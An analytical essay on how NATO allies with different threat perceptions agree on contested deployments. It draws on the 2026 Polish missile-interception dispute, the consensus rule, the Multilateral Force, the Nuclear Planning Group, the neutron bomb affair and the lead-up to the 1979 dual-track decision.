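# How allies with different views of a threat agree on a contested deployment

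## Why allies see threats differently and still have to decide together

A military alliance is a standing promise among governments to help defend one another. Its members seldom agree on how dangerous their common adversary is, but they have to make some decisions together, such as whether to put missiles or troops on a member's territory or accept a common limit on a weapon. Twelve states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949, and it now has 32 members in Europe and North America. Its members have a long record of making such decisions and arguing over them. In the past few years, governments have begun to have similar arguments about artificial intelligence.

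A contested deployment is the stationing or release of a military or technological capability that some allies want and others resist. Each government enters the argument over it with its own threat perception, which is its estimate of how likely a danger is and how much it would harm its own country.

NATO had a dispute of this kind at the end of 2026. On 20 November, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, three cruise missiles came down in eastern Poland, near thousands of NATO troops on exercise. Poland proposed shooting down missiles heading for NATO territory while they were still over Ukraine. It took the plan to the other members' ambassadors on 23 November, according to madata.gr's *ΝΑΤΟ*, and the foreign ministers discussed it on 2 December. Lithuania, Canada and Iceland were receptive, Sweden's minister pointed to legal complications, and Belgium's stressed the need to prevent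 escalation, according to UA.News' *NATO countries have not reached an agreement on shooting down Russian missiles*, which relays reporting by Politico. The article also cites two diplomats who said that some allies opposed the idea outright.

The United States, which has by far the largest forces in NATO, did not object. Its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, thought the idea uncontroversial, as Euronews reported in *Not 'controversial' if Poland shoots down Russian missiles, Rubio says* (2026). The request came from a member with missile debris on its soil. The plan still stalled because the ministers could not agree, as NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, conceded (Stan, *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO*, 2026).

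### Where the estimates come from

Geography explains much of why allies see threats differently. Finland, unlike Spain, shares a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia. In Fox News' *NATO's eastern flank races to rearm*, John Deni of the US Army War College finds it unsurprising that eastern members buy weapons faster and spend more than western ones, since they are closest to the threat. Requests for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can make when it believes its security is under threat, are a cruder measure but show a similar pattern. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* lists nine requests up to September 2025. Türkiye made five, over Iraq, Syria and terrorism, and eastern members made the other four, all about Russia. No member in western Europe or North America made any.

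NATO's southern and eastern members rank threats differently. Defence24's *Strategic empathy*, an essay by a veteran of NATO meetings, describes how Tallinn and Warsaw see Russia as an existential military threat. Southern capitals take Russia seriously too, but instability in North Africa, terrorism, migration and insecurity at sea can have more direct consequences at home. Members quarrel over these priorities when the alliance allocates scarce forces and attention. During talks on the forces that each member must provide by 2029, one diplomat complained that NATO's plans focused too much on the north, according to Newsbeast's *Τα 5 σημεία τριβής που θα διαμορφώσουν τα πολεμικά σχέδια του ΝΑΤΟ*.

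Distance does not explain everything. Iceland and Canada are far from the Polish border but were receptive to the Polish plan, while Sweden, which faces Russia across the Baltic, raised legal doubts. History explains some of the rest. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were under Soviet rule until 1991. Further west, countries may be influenced more by memories of their own armies. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003), a report for the US Congress, connects French caution about force with the officers who tried to overthrow President de Gaulle in the early 1960s, and German caution with the crimes of the Wehrmacht and the Gestapo. Such memories affect how much freedom a government will give its generals, whatever it thinks of the adversary.

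Allies also see threats differently because of dependence, which can tie a government to the adversary as well as to its allies. In the early 1980s western Europe quarrelled with the United States over a pipeline that was to bring it Soviet gas. This was one of the disputes that prompted *NATO Politico-Military Consultation* (Kennedy, 1984), a study by a US Army colonel. Kennedy also observes that in the first years of the Cold War the European members had little choice but to adopt American strategy, because American forces dominated the alliance. The United States was then the dominant ally, meaning the member whose forces or technology the others depend on, and it still is in most of the cases discussed below. Its own ranking of threats has changed, however. The Trump administration puts China first, and its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told allies in February 2025 that the United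 States could no longer be the main guarantor of European security.

Governments also answer to voters, who have their own idea of what is dangerous. Before 2025 Spain spent 1.28 percent of its output on defence, the lowest share in the alliance. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, refused to accept the new target of 5 percent by 2035 and argued that Spain could meet its obligations for less. Northern governments thought this unfair, and President Trump threatened tariffs, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μαύρο πρόβατο» η Ισπανία στο ΝΑΤΟ*.

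*What explains the transatlantic rift?*, a June 2025 Atlantic Council article that draws on 98 interviews with current and former policymakers, makes the strongest claim for how much threat perception explains allied behaviour. It holds that different threats, and different perceptions of them, account for the major defence decisions of six leading allies, from their budgets to where they place their forces. That seems broadly right for Poland and for the American turn to Asia. But interviews are a weak test of the claim, because an official who has to defend a small defence budget has a reason to describe the threat as small. In some cases, the budget may well shape the estimate of the threat.

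Defence24 concludes that NATO cannot win an argument about whose insecurity is more legitimate. If that is correct, allies have to base a joint decision on something other than a shared estimate of the danger.

### Two fears, and two negotiations at once

Allies also worry about each other. In a 1984 article on what he called the alliance security dilemma, the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave these worries the names that most later writers use. Abandonment is a state's fear that its ally will leave the alliance or fail to help when needed. Entrapment is its fear of being dragged into a conflict over an ally's interests that it only partly shares.

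A government that fears abandonment can commit more firmly to its ally and support it in every dispute, but that makes it more likely to be drawn into the ally's war. If it keeps its distance to avoid that war, the ally has less reason to come to its aid. Snyder expected the more dependent partner to worry more about abandonment, and so to give way more often.

Allies voiced both fears in September 2025, after Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Russian fighters entered Estonia's. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, promised a tough reaction to violations, while the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, warned against an "escalation trap", SpaceWar reported. A government that thinks war with Russia quite likely can resist a deployment because it expects the deployment to bring the war closer, so Pistorius's warning doesn't imply that he thought Russia harmless. Lithuania's foreign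 minister, Kęstutis Budrys, took the opposite view in December 2026. He agreed that NATO should not provoke Moscow but argued that doing nothing would signal to Russia that it could act without restraint, according to Digi24's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei*. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how a response would affect the danger, and two governments that agree on how great the danger is could still disagree about that.

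A government that has made up its own mind still needs support at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. At Level I, the government bargains with other governments. At Level II, it bargains with the parliament, parties and interest groups at home whose approval it needs. Putnam's central concept is the win-set, which is all the international agreements that would gain enough support at home. Governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

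Domestic institutions help determine the size of a country's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. For a military operation outside NATO territory and not covered by NATO's mutual defence clause, German law requires a simple majority in parliament and Hungarian law requires two thirds, so a proposal with the same share of support can pass in Germany and fail in Hungary. Denmark and Norway have historically refused to have nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime, which rules out any agreement that would require it before talks start.

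A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that a government could get approved at home, makes failure more likely but can also help that government bargain. A minister who can credibly say that parliament will accept nothing more can use that limit to win concessions. Putnam also distinguished between governments that break an agreement because it suits them and those that break it because they cannot get it approved at home. The distinction matters for any deployment that takes years to carry out, though allies may have trouble telling which has happened.

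When a win-set is narrow, allies can offer a side payment, which is money, weapons, access or a political favour that an ally receives in return for its consent. One diplomat in the Reporter.gr account suggested such a trade, saying that Italy and Portugal should do more for the defence of the north, especially if they want help with migration from Africa and the Middle East.

### How NATO decides without a vote

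The North Atlantic Treaty contains few rules on how its members make decisions. It requires unanimous agreement before they invite a new state to join. For nearly everything else, they follow the consensus rule, a custom not written in the treaty. Nobody votes, and a decision stands only if no member objects. NATO applies the rule in every committee, up to the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit. Leo Michel, who was director for NATO policy at the Pentagon from 2000 to 2002, explains how it works in a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI).

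A proposal can come from the secretary general, a member government or the International Staff, NATO's own civil service, though in practice the staff plays the leading role. Before anyone formally submits a text, officials discuss it in dozens of committees, in talks between national delegations and on visits to capitals, looking for objections and suggesting compromises. Most of the deciding happens during these discussions, before the Council sees a paper.

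Kennedy's study outlines the daily business in the 1980s. A committee of deputy ambassadors met several times a week, the ambassadors had lunch together weekly, and the secretary general held informal meetings that nobody recorded. When an American proposal concerned forces on an ally's territory, Kennedy thought ordinary courtesy required a private talk with that government first. That ally, known as the host state, usually has the most to lose from a surprise. Private talks could also reduce a dispute to the few points that needed settling.

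Some early consultations exclude most of the alliance. In the 1980s and 1990s, senior American, British, French and German officials met as the "Quad" to discuss sensitive matters before the other allies heard of them. Italy resented this, and the four began to include it case by case, as the "Quint". In the early 2000s, the Americans resented a suggestion by some Europeans that members of the European Union should consult among themselves before NATO meetings and perhaps act as a bloc. Small groups make agreement easier to prepare, but they cause resentment among the allies left out, each of whom can still object later.

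In 1956 a committee of three, the "Three Wise Men", said that allies should discuss a problem "before national positions become fixed", and that a government which departs from a consensus owes the others an explanation. The United States, the dominant ally, had already expressed a reservation. Its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in 1954 that a country with worldwide interests might find it difficult to consult its allies in every case, and that in a sudden emergency action mattered more than discussion. Kennedy reviewed the legal position and concluded that the duty to consult is mainly political, so a government that ignores it loses influence and goodwill.

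If consultation has gone well but some representatives lack final instructions, the chair can use the silence procedure. The chair circulates a draft, which is adopted unless a member objects in writing by a set deadline. An objection "breaks silence", and the text normally goes back to the relevant committee for more work. NATO traditionally does not say publicly who objected, although governments leak the names when it benefits them. Neither the secretary general nor the staff can overrule a member, and members have no formal way to abstain.

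FOI insists that the difference between letting a text pass and voting for it matters enormously. The reason is domestic politics, Putnam's second table. A minister who votes yes has to defend that vote in parliament, while one who merely sent no letter of objection can say that the country did not stand in its allies' way, as Greece could when it let the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo go ahead. *To Protect the Pledge*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, calls this a way to save face and argues that it makes consensus more likely. Allies that consent to an operation are also not firmly obliged to send forces to it.

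Gallis adds that because silence counts as agreement, a government that objects has to act, and it may prefer to keep quiet if it expects to be alone. Writing a letter of objection is easier when other governments object too.

Gallis notes that negotiators also sometimes choose a vague phrase so that each government can explain the decision to its public in its own way. After the Russian incursions of September 2025, all 32 members endorsed a statement that allies would respond "in the manner, timing, and domain of our choosing". KION described the statement as landing "somewhere in the middle". Poland and Germany could both accept this wording, which committed neither to anything specific. Even this kind of solution failed in December 2026. Digi24, again citing Politico, reports that the ministers could not agree on a joint statement with a firm message to Moscow.

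Critics think the consensus rule gives too much power to a single obstructive member. Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* called for majority voting, so that one state serving Russian interests could not paralyse the alliance in a grave crisis. The worry is reasonable, but majority voting would be hard to adopt. FOI doubts that members would ever accept a voting formula under which the United States could never be outvoted, and the United States seems unlikely to accept any other. Members would also have to agree to the change by consensus.

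The veto also stops only action in NATO's name, and governments can still act outside the alliance. In December 2026, Romania's foreign minister raised the possibility that individual states might respond to Russian violations if the allies could not agree. In an earlier round of talks on protecting Ukraine's skies, much of the discussion was between individual governments rather than collectively at NATO, according to Semafor's *Inside the NATO debate over protecting Ukraine’s skies* (2024).

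### A simple condition for joining

A small inequality helps to show how governments with very different estimates can end up behind the same decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government calculates this way. State *i* joins if

p·L + V + R ≥ C

Here p is the state's own estimate of the probability that the threat comes about, and L is the loss the deployment would prevent if it does. V is the value to the state of whatever else comes with the decision. R is the harm the state would suffer if it broke with its allies, and C is the burden it takes on by joining.

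Of Snyder's two fears, the risk of entrapment is part of C, along with money and trouble at home. The fear that offended allies will be less helpful later is on the opposite side, as part of R, which also includes threats such as Trump's tariffs.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 15 for everyone. A frontline state puts the probability at 0.30, an inland state at 0.10 and a distant state at 0.05. Counting only the threat, the frontline state gets 30, which is more than C, so it joins. The inland state gets 10 and the distant state gets 5, so both refuse. The allies then add measures worth 4 to the inland state and 6 to the distant state. If these two broke ranks, the inland state would lose 3 and the distant state would lose 5.

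| State | p·L | V | R | Total | C | Joins on the threat alone? | Joins with V and R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Inland | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 15 | No | Yes |
| Distant | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 15 | No | Yes |

All three join, though none has changed its estimate. The additions have lowered the probability at which joining makes sense, (C − V − R) / L, from 0.15 to 0.08 for the inland state and from 0.15 to 0.04 for the distant one.

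In this example, neither addition would have been enough alone. With V but not R, the inland state reaches 14 and the distant state 11. With R but not V, they reach 13 and 10. This is usual for a package, a set of measures that allies adopt together because no single part would have won everyone's consent. The best-known example is NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles and offer arms talks at the same time. The frontline state has 15 to spare. If the units were comparable between countries, it could pay for all of V, which totals 10, and still be better off than without a decision.

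Any fixed value for R, the penalty for breaking ranks, is doubtful because it depends on what the other governments do. Gallis's remark about lone objectors applies here. Suppose R is 3 for the inland state and 5 for the distant state if each refuses alone, but 0 and 2 if they refuse together. With company, their totals become 14 and 13, and both refuse. The same governments, with the same estimates and package, can therefore all stay silent or end up with a blocked decision, depending on whether the doubters expect others to join them.

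Under the consensus rule, a doubtful state weighs the threat in full only because its objection can stop the deployment. If the deployment would go ahead regardless, the state could enjoy the protection and leave the burden to others, and p·L would give it no reason to join. Since consent does not oblige it to take part, it can give up much less than 15 by not objecting. If not objecting meant giving up only 4, even the distant state would let the decision pass because of the threat alone.

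The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's numbers, so it leaves out bluffing. The inland state needs a V of only 2 to reach 15, but if it can persuade its allies that its parliament has raised the true cost to 20, they will have to offer 7. The state would then be using what Putnam calls a small win-set as a bargaining tool. Allies who suspect a bluff may refuse to offer more even though the higher cost is real.

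It also leaves out how allies revise their estimates of a threat after events, though the revised estimates don't always move closer together. The missiles of November 2026 gave Poland a reason to ask for more and reminded other governments how easily the war could spread. UNN's *Rutte* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, reports that NATO said it would deploy a surveillance aircraft to Poland, a measure that didn't require allies to agree on which lesson was right.

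Finally, governments sometimes persuade one another. Harlan Cleveland, a former American ambassador to NATO whom Kennedy cites, thought that explaining a policy to allies improved it, because a government can fool itself more easily than it can fool foreigners. The inland state would join without any package if argument raised its estimate from 0.10 to 0.15. Simon Serfaty, a sceptic in the same study, held that consultation presupposes a consensus and does not create one. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right in a given case, because a persuaded government and a compensated one both stay silent when the deadline passes, though they may well behave differently once the compensation runs out.

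## The shared nuclear fleet and the neutron bomb: two failures, 1960 to 1978

Between 1960 and 1978 NATO twice failed to agree on new American nuclear weapons for Europe. The United States first offered its allies part-ownership of a fleet of missile ships, but many of them hesitated until Washington stopped pressing the plan. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter wanted the allies to commit to a new warhead before he built it, while they wanted him to commit first. He pulled out when a compromise was almost ready. Between the two failures, the allies set up the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee that gives governments without nuclear weapons a part in nuclear planning.

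### The Multilateral Force

The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 and was developing missiles that could reach American cities. European governments began to wonder whether an American president would still use nuclear weapons to defend them. Strategists use the term "coupling" for whatever makes an attack on Europe likely to bring in American strategic nuclear forces. A government that thought coupling was weak had a reason to want its own bomb. Britain already had one, and France tested its first in 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons, but Washington feared that it would change its mind, perhaps with French help, according to the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a study of Dutch cabinet minutes.

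Washington responded by proposing the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that the participating allies would own jointly, with crews from several countries and American Polaris missiles on board. President Kennedy endorsed the idea of a multilateral force in May 1961. In December 1962 he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed at Nassau to bring existing nuclear forces under NATO and to create a multilateral one. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials hoped to consolidate Europe's defence without giving up control of strategic weapons, and to give the West Germans a reasonable part in managing NATO's nuclear arms.

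These aims were hard to combine. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, made it clear in June 1963 that the president would keep the power to use the weapons. Allies would help pay for the ships and supply sailors, but the fleet would do little to reassure any ally that feared the president would hold back in a crisis.

If allies shared the decision through vetoes, a country could block a launch it opposed, but it could also block one its neighbour needed. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, an article on how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed in 1963 that five members decide by majority vote in wartime. No US president was likely to accept a system in which three countries without nuclear weapons could outvote the United States and Britain and order a nuclear attack.

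West Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey joined the working group on the fleet in 1963. Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands declined to join but stayed informed. France saw the Nassau agreement as a threat to western European cohesion. The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, complained that Washington gave the Germans so much attention that Moscow would think the whole project was a cover for arming them.

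In the Dutch cabinet, the same worry about Germany led ministers to opposite conclusions. The defence minister, Simon Visser, wanted to draw the Germans into a joint force so that they would not build their own nuclear weapons, as France had. Marga Klompé, the minister of social affairs, objected that this would simply give them access to nuclear weapons. Later that year the foreign ministry listed six advantages of the fleet, all of them political, such as tying the United States more closely to Europe. Visser's successor, Piet de Jong, called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". His ministry thought that the West already had more nuclear weapons than it needed and that the ships would take money from conventional forces.

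The Dutch still edged towards joining, partly because they expected the project to go ahead. The prime minister had argued early in 1963 that it would be better to take part than to be left out. In November the cabinet agreed to join the talks without committing itself to the force, and in February 1964 it assigned 20 to 25 servicemen to an experimental ship with a mixed crew. De Jong still thought in October 1964 that the Americans would force the plan through. The cabinet never took a final position, and Luns told his colleagues that they did not need one until the British had negotiated with the Americans and then with the Germans.

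By then the fleet had become linked to a quarrel over European grain prices. President de Gaulle was threatening to withdraw from the European Economic Community, and the Dutch prime minister feared that the fleet would drive France further away. The Belgian foreign minister and the German chancellor considered combining the fleet and European political cooperation in one package. Luns and Jean Monnet, one of the Community's founders, believed that this would give de Gaulle an excuse to veto both. Here a package would have made agreement harder, because an opponent of one part could have blocked the other.

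The British proposed a modified plan, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which, according to the Wilson Center, was arguably a way to kill the original. On 17 December 1964 President Johnson signed a memorandum stating that the United States would not "press for a binding agreement". He leaked it to the *New York Times* so that the fleet's supporters on his staff would have to comply.

The idea of a shared fleet stayed on the agenda until 1966, when it obstructed talks with Moscow on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. William Foster, the chief American arms control official, told West German ministers that July that he personally saw no sense in holding out for a "hardware solution". He added that Congress was very unlikely to change the law against transferring nuclear weapons, according to a declassified history published by the National Security Archive. American and Soviet negotiators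 then wrote the treaty to be compatible with NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, as Alberque (2017) shows in a study for the French research institute Ifri.

Washington let the fleet lapse because it was dividing the allies it was supposed to unite. American pressure had been one of the main reasons for doubtful governments to take part. Much of the Dutch case for joining was R in the previous section's inequality, which is what the Netherlands would lose by standing apart from a project that others would complete. Once Johnson stopped pressing, R fell, and the Dutch had no incentive to rescue a weapon that their defence ministry thought useless.

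### The Nuclear Planning Group

In mid-1965 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a committee of defence ministers to discuss nuclear policy. Its work led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which the allies founded in December 1966. Only seven countries sat in the group at a time, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other eligible members took one-year turns in the remaining three. Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey filled these at the first meeting, in Washington in April 1967. A larger committee, open to every NATO member, met once a year until 1973 to approve the group's proposals. The rotation ended in 1979, and every ally except France now belongs to the group.

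West Germany thus got a permanent place in nuclear planning without sharing ownership of any missiles. Members could discuss doctrine, plans and the weapons the United States was developing, and could propose changes. The Dutch worked to increase the influence of smaller countries and helped shape policy on demonstrative use, meaning the use of a nuclear weapon mainly as a warning.

The group dealt with policy in peacetime. For wartime, the allies had agreed on guidelines in Athens in 1962. They would consult before using nuclear weapons against a limited attack that conventional forces could not hold, and they expected to consult if the Soviet Union launched a large conventional attack. They accepted that there would be hardly any time to consult if it used nuclear weapons first. In 1968 they also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, meaning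 those on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons and those that supplied the warheads or the means of delivery. Neither agreement gave a country without nuclear weapons a veto.

American officials resisted anything more definite. In the summer of 1968, NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent all members a questionnaire asking who would take the final decision and how. The United States deliberately did not answer. The next year, the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Brosio that detailed procedures could paralyse the decision and tempt Moscow to test the alliance. An American memorandum from 1969 went further, stating that Washington need not consult NATO even about a formal request from the alliance's own commander until it had tentatively decided to grant it. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that "the development of a collective view" was not the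 objective of consultation.

An ally's opinion could hardly have counted for much if it would hear of a request only after Washington had provisionally approved it. The view that consultation mainly secured consent is therefore persuasive for the use of weapons in war, but weaker for peacetime policy. In June 1977 the Dutch defence minister, Bram Stemerdink, asked the group for a comprehensive review of NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, and his colleagues eventually endorsed it. He also delayed decisions on Dutch nuclear tasks to put pressure on them, and several allies responded by reminding him that deterrence was a shared risk.

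Host states could get more in private talks than the whole alliance got in committee. Italy already had dual-key control over the American Jupiter missiles on its territory, so neither government could fire them alone. It asked for the same arrangement for every nuclear weapon there, and the United States agreed after first trying to satisfy it with vague wording. Italy could bargain because the Americans wanted to use its territory. West Germany obtained a promise of consultation from Washington and, in 1971, another from London, although the British promised only to consult the chancellor, not to obtain his agreement.

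The Wilson Center takes the planning group's easy development as a sign that the allies strongly wanted nuclear cooperation. They probably did, but the group also required much less of them than the fleet had, since no government had to buy ships or defend a new weapon in parliament. Some governments may even have preferred a limited voice. In the 1950s, Danish officials had worried that if the public knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, it would demand that the government say no. West German officials saw an advantage in leaving the decision to Washington, because a slow decision could mean the destruction of the German interior.

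The planning group gave its members real influence over policy and made it easier for them to accept that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it did little to prepare their voters. When the neutron bomb became public in 1977, Pentagon officials told Dutch diplomats that the United States had raised the weapon with its allies as many as four times, without any notable reaction. The Dutch foreign ministry thought the Americans had provided too little information. Both may have been right, since officials have little reason to ask for more information when they don't expect a public argument.

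### The neutron bomb affair

The neutron bomb was an enhanced radiation warhead, designed for artillery and a short-range missile called Lance. It produced less blast than an ordinary nuclear warhead but more of the radiation that could disable tank crews. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks than NATO, and NATO planners hoped the warhead could stop them with less damage to German towns. Critics replied that a weapon with fewer side effects would be easier to use, making nuclear war more likely. Supporters thought a more usable weapon would be a better deterrent.

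On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* reporter Walter Pincus revealed that an energy budget included money for the neutron bomb. The news surprised Carter's senior advisers, and the bomb soon gained a reputation as a weapon that would kill people but spare buildings. In July Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a symbol of "the perversion of thought".

Allied governments were less hostile to the neutron bomb than their publics, but they feared endorsing it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that NATO officials wanted the weapon but were "terrified by the political consequences" of endorsing it (quoted in Gizmodo). Secretary of State Cyrus Vance expected the Europeans to accept production if Washington pressed them, and to "breathe easier" if Carter cancelled it. Most accounts of the affair include these reports. *Prelude to the Euromissile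 Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015), a history based on American, Dutch and German files, is the fullest account cited here.

Carter also had doubts. Arms reduction was central to his foreign policy and, according to Brzezinski, he did not want the world to see him as an ogre. The Senate would release the money only if he certified that the weapon was in the national interest. Because the weapon was for the defence of Europe, he needed European support to certify it. In August the White House announced that he would consult the allies before deciding, which in practice meant asking them to endorse the weapon and be willing to deploy it.

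Chancellor Helmut Schmidt wanted the opposite order. He told Brzezinski in September that the United States should first decide alone whether to produce the warhead. NATO would then decide on deployment and name the countries last, and West Germany could not be the only one. Schmidt's Social Democrats disliked the weapon, but his coalition partner and the opposition would have attacked him for rejecting it. He thought it would take two to three years to win over a majority of his coalition.

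Over the winter, American and West German officials worked out a package. On 20 January 1978 the West German security cabinet agreed to accept the warheads if arms talks failed and if some were also deployed elsewhere. The United States presented the package to NATO on 24 February. Under its terms, the United States would announce production but forgo deployment if the Soviet Union did the same with the SS-20, a new medium-range missile that could reach western Europe. The allies would support the announcement and say they were ready to accept the warheads if the Soviet Union refused. Fred Mulley, the British defence secretary, had already wondered why the Soviet Union would give anything up to prevent the deployment of a weapon that did not yet exist.

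The Dutch were the hardest to include. A campaign led by the country's Communist Party eventually collected 1.2 million signatures against the bomb, and the churches opposed it too. The new defence minister, Roelof Kruisinga, broke with the cabinet's cautious line and resigned on 3 March. Five days later parliament passed a non-binding resolution against production. Other ministers disliked the weapon much as Kruisinga did, but in their meetings they had discussed only procedure, perhaps because debating the weapon itself might have ended the coalition.

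Under the proposed compromise, NATO's secretary general would announce that the alliance supported the package, and the Netherlands, like many other members, would make no comment. Carter's advisers took it to him on the weekend of 18 March, and he rejected it, arguing that he still had no clear evidence that anyone would deploy the warheads.

On 30 March an American official told the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that Carter was "strongly leaning" against production, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State*. Genscher flew to Washington, where on 4 April Carter asked him who would publicly commit to deployment and whether West Germany would do so alone. Genscher could only repeat his government's conditions.

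On 7 April 1978 President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb. He had wanted to cancel it, but his advisers persuaded him to postpone. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978), he tied the final decision to Soviet restraint and ordered the army's short-range weapons modernised so that the enhanced radiation components could be installed later.

### Who commits first

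Each government had made its consent depend on something that another government had not yet done.

| Government | What it might do | What it wanted first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Produce the warhead | A firm allied commitment to deploy it |
| West Germany | Accept it on German soil | American production, NATO support, failed arms talks and a second host |
| Belgium | Perhaps accept it later | Failed arms talks |
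| Netherlands | Keep quiet about a NATO announcement | No obligation to host it |

Carter and Schmidt were each waiting for the other. A package could solve that problem by having both sides announce their decisions together, but it could not provide a second host. Dutch officials told the Germans on 7 March that deployment in their country was out of the question. Belgian officials conceded privately that the weapon would become inevitable if arms talks failed, but that was not an offer to host it. The package left the question of a second host until after the talks, which suited Schmidt but meant that Carter would have to build an unpopular weapon before knowing whether anyone would take it.

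A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why reassurance from Bonn might not have been enough. Let *q* be the probability that the allies would deploy the warhead once it existed, B the benefit to the president if they did, and K his loss if he built it and they refused. Leaving aside a deal with Moscow, he should produce it only if

q·B > (1 − q)·K, or q > K / (B + K)

If B is 2 and K is 3, *q* has to be above 0.6. Suppose the chance of a second host coming forward is 0.5, and West Germany would then keep its promise with a probability of 0.8. Then *q* is 0.4. Even if Carter trusted Schmidt completely, *q* would be only 0.5, still too low. He needed better news from Belgium or the Netherlands, but the compromise allowed both governments to say nothing.

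Carter could learn almost nothing about *q* from an ally's silence, because declining to comment was easy both for a government that meant to take the warheads and for one that never would. Richard Burt, a New York Times correspondent, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Carter and the Neutron Bomb* that the allies preferred to follow the Americans, on whom their security depended, while the president wanted everything out in the open.

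The missing host may not have been Carter's only reason. Van Dijk finds no evidence that he singled out the Dutch, and thinks he responded to a general lack of political support as well as to his own reluctance. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, concludes that Carter thought the political drawbacks outweighed the military gains, and that contradictory ideas had already hampered his policy. A president who valued the weapon more would have had a larger B and might have accepted the same package. Production did not strictly require a host either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*, Ronald Reagan had the weapons built after 1981 and kept them in storage. Carter's demand for a commitment was reasonable, but it was probably also a way of testing a decision he did not want to make.

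Carter made that demand decisive very late. Brzezinski later took some of the blame for not keeping him informed of the talks with the allies. As a result, governments spent months preparing for an announcement that the president had not accepted. On 20 March an aide urged Brzezinski to dissuade Carter from reversing course. Handwritten notes on the aide's memorandum say that the West Germans, and even the Dutch and Danes, had their people "in line" and feared that the arrangement would collapse.

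Accepting the compromise had hurt Schmidt considerably within his own party, and he blamed Carter for abandoning it. Time's *More fallout from the nondecision on the neutron weapon* judged that relations between the United States and West Germany had fallen to their lowest point since the war. West German officials felt confirmed in their doubts about whether Carter could lead the alliance. Schmidt was more careful in public. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he telephoned Carter after a parliamentary debate to say that he had rejected the opposition's harsh criticism of them both and had stressed their countries' friendship.

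Some Americans thought that Schmidt received too little of the blame. Robert Hunter, who worked for Brzezinski, recalled that the Germans would deploy only if the Dutch did, that the Dutch would not, and that Carter then took the blame for a decision the allies had made for him. His account fairly explains why the neutron bomb had no host country, but not why Washington offered a package that included Bonn's condition and then rejected it a few weeks later because of that condition.

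The allies had little new reason to doubt that the United States would defend them. But they had learned that an American president might drop a plan after they had suffered politically for supporting it, which gave them a reason to wait longer before committing themselves the next time. The Dutch had lost little when the fleet plan collapsed because they had stalled and never taken a position, whereas Schmidt had taken one on the neutron bomb.

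The damage also made it harder for Washington to ignore the next request from Europe. In *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, Burr (2009) lists the neutron bomb "fiasco" among the pressures that kept longer-range missiles under discussion while NATO's new High Level Group studied the question. The Carter administration had not yet decided that such missiles were necessary, and West Germany still refused to be the only country on the continent to host them.

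## How NATO agreed in 1979 to deploy missiles and offer talks

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers met in Brussels and agreed to station 572 American nuclear missiles in western Europe. They also supported an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. Historians call this the dual-track decision. President Carter had postponed production of the neutron bomb only twenty months earlier.

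The allies never agreed on how dangerous the Soviet missiles were. The American records that Burr collected show that the allies came to support the same plan for different reasons, though two of the intended host states still hesitated to commit to it.

### What the SS-20 meant to each government

The Soviet Union was replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, more accurate and carried several warheads. It was also deploying a new bomber, the Backfire. NATO had aircraft in Britain that could reach Soviet territory, but no land-based missiles that could.

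West German officials thought this weakened the link between Europe's defence and American strategic forces. Lutsch (2020), in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, quotes a scenario that the diplomat Klaus Blech put to American officials in October 1978. Once a nuclear war had begun in Europe, NATO would run out of medium-range weapons well before the Soviet Union did. The American president would then have to decide, before the Soviet leadership did, whether to use strategic weapons and so risk American cities. If Moscow expected him to hold back, it would have less to fear from starting a war. In December, Chancellor Schmidt told Henry Kissinger he doubted the Americans would use their strategic forces in a crisis unless this problem was solved.

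American officials were not convinced. One told Blech's delegation that only perceptions had changed and that the strategic situation was fundamentally the same. Walter Stützle of the West German defence ministry answered that "reality was changed".

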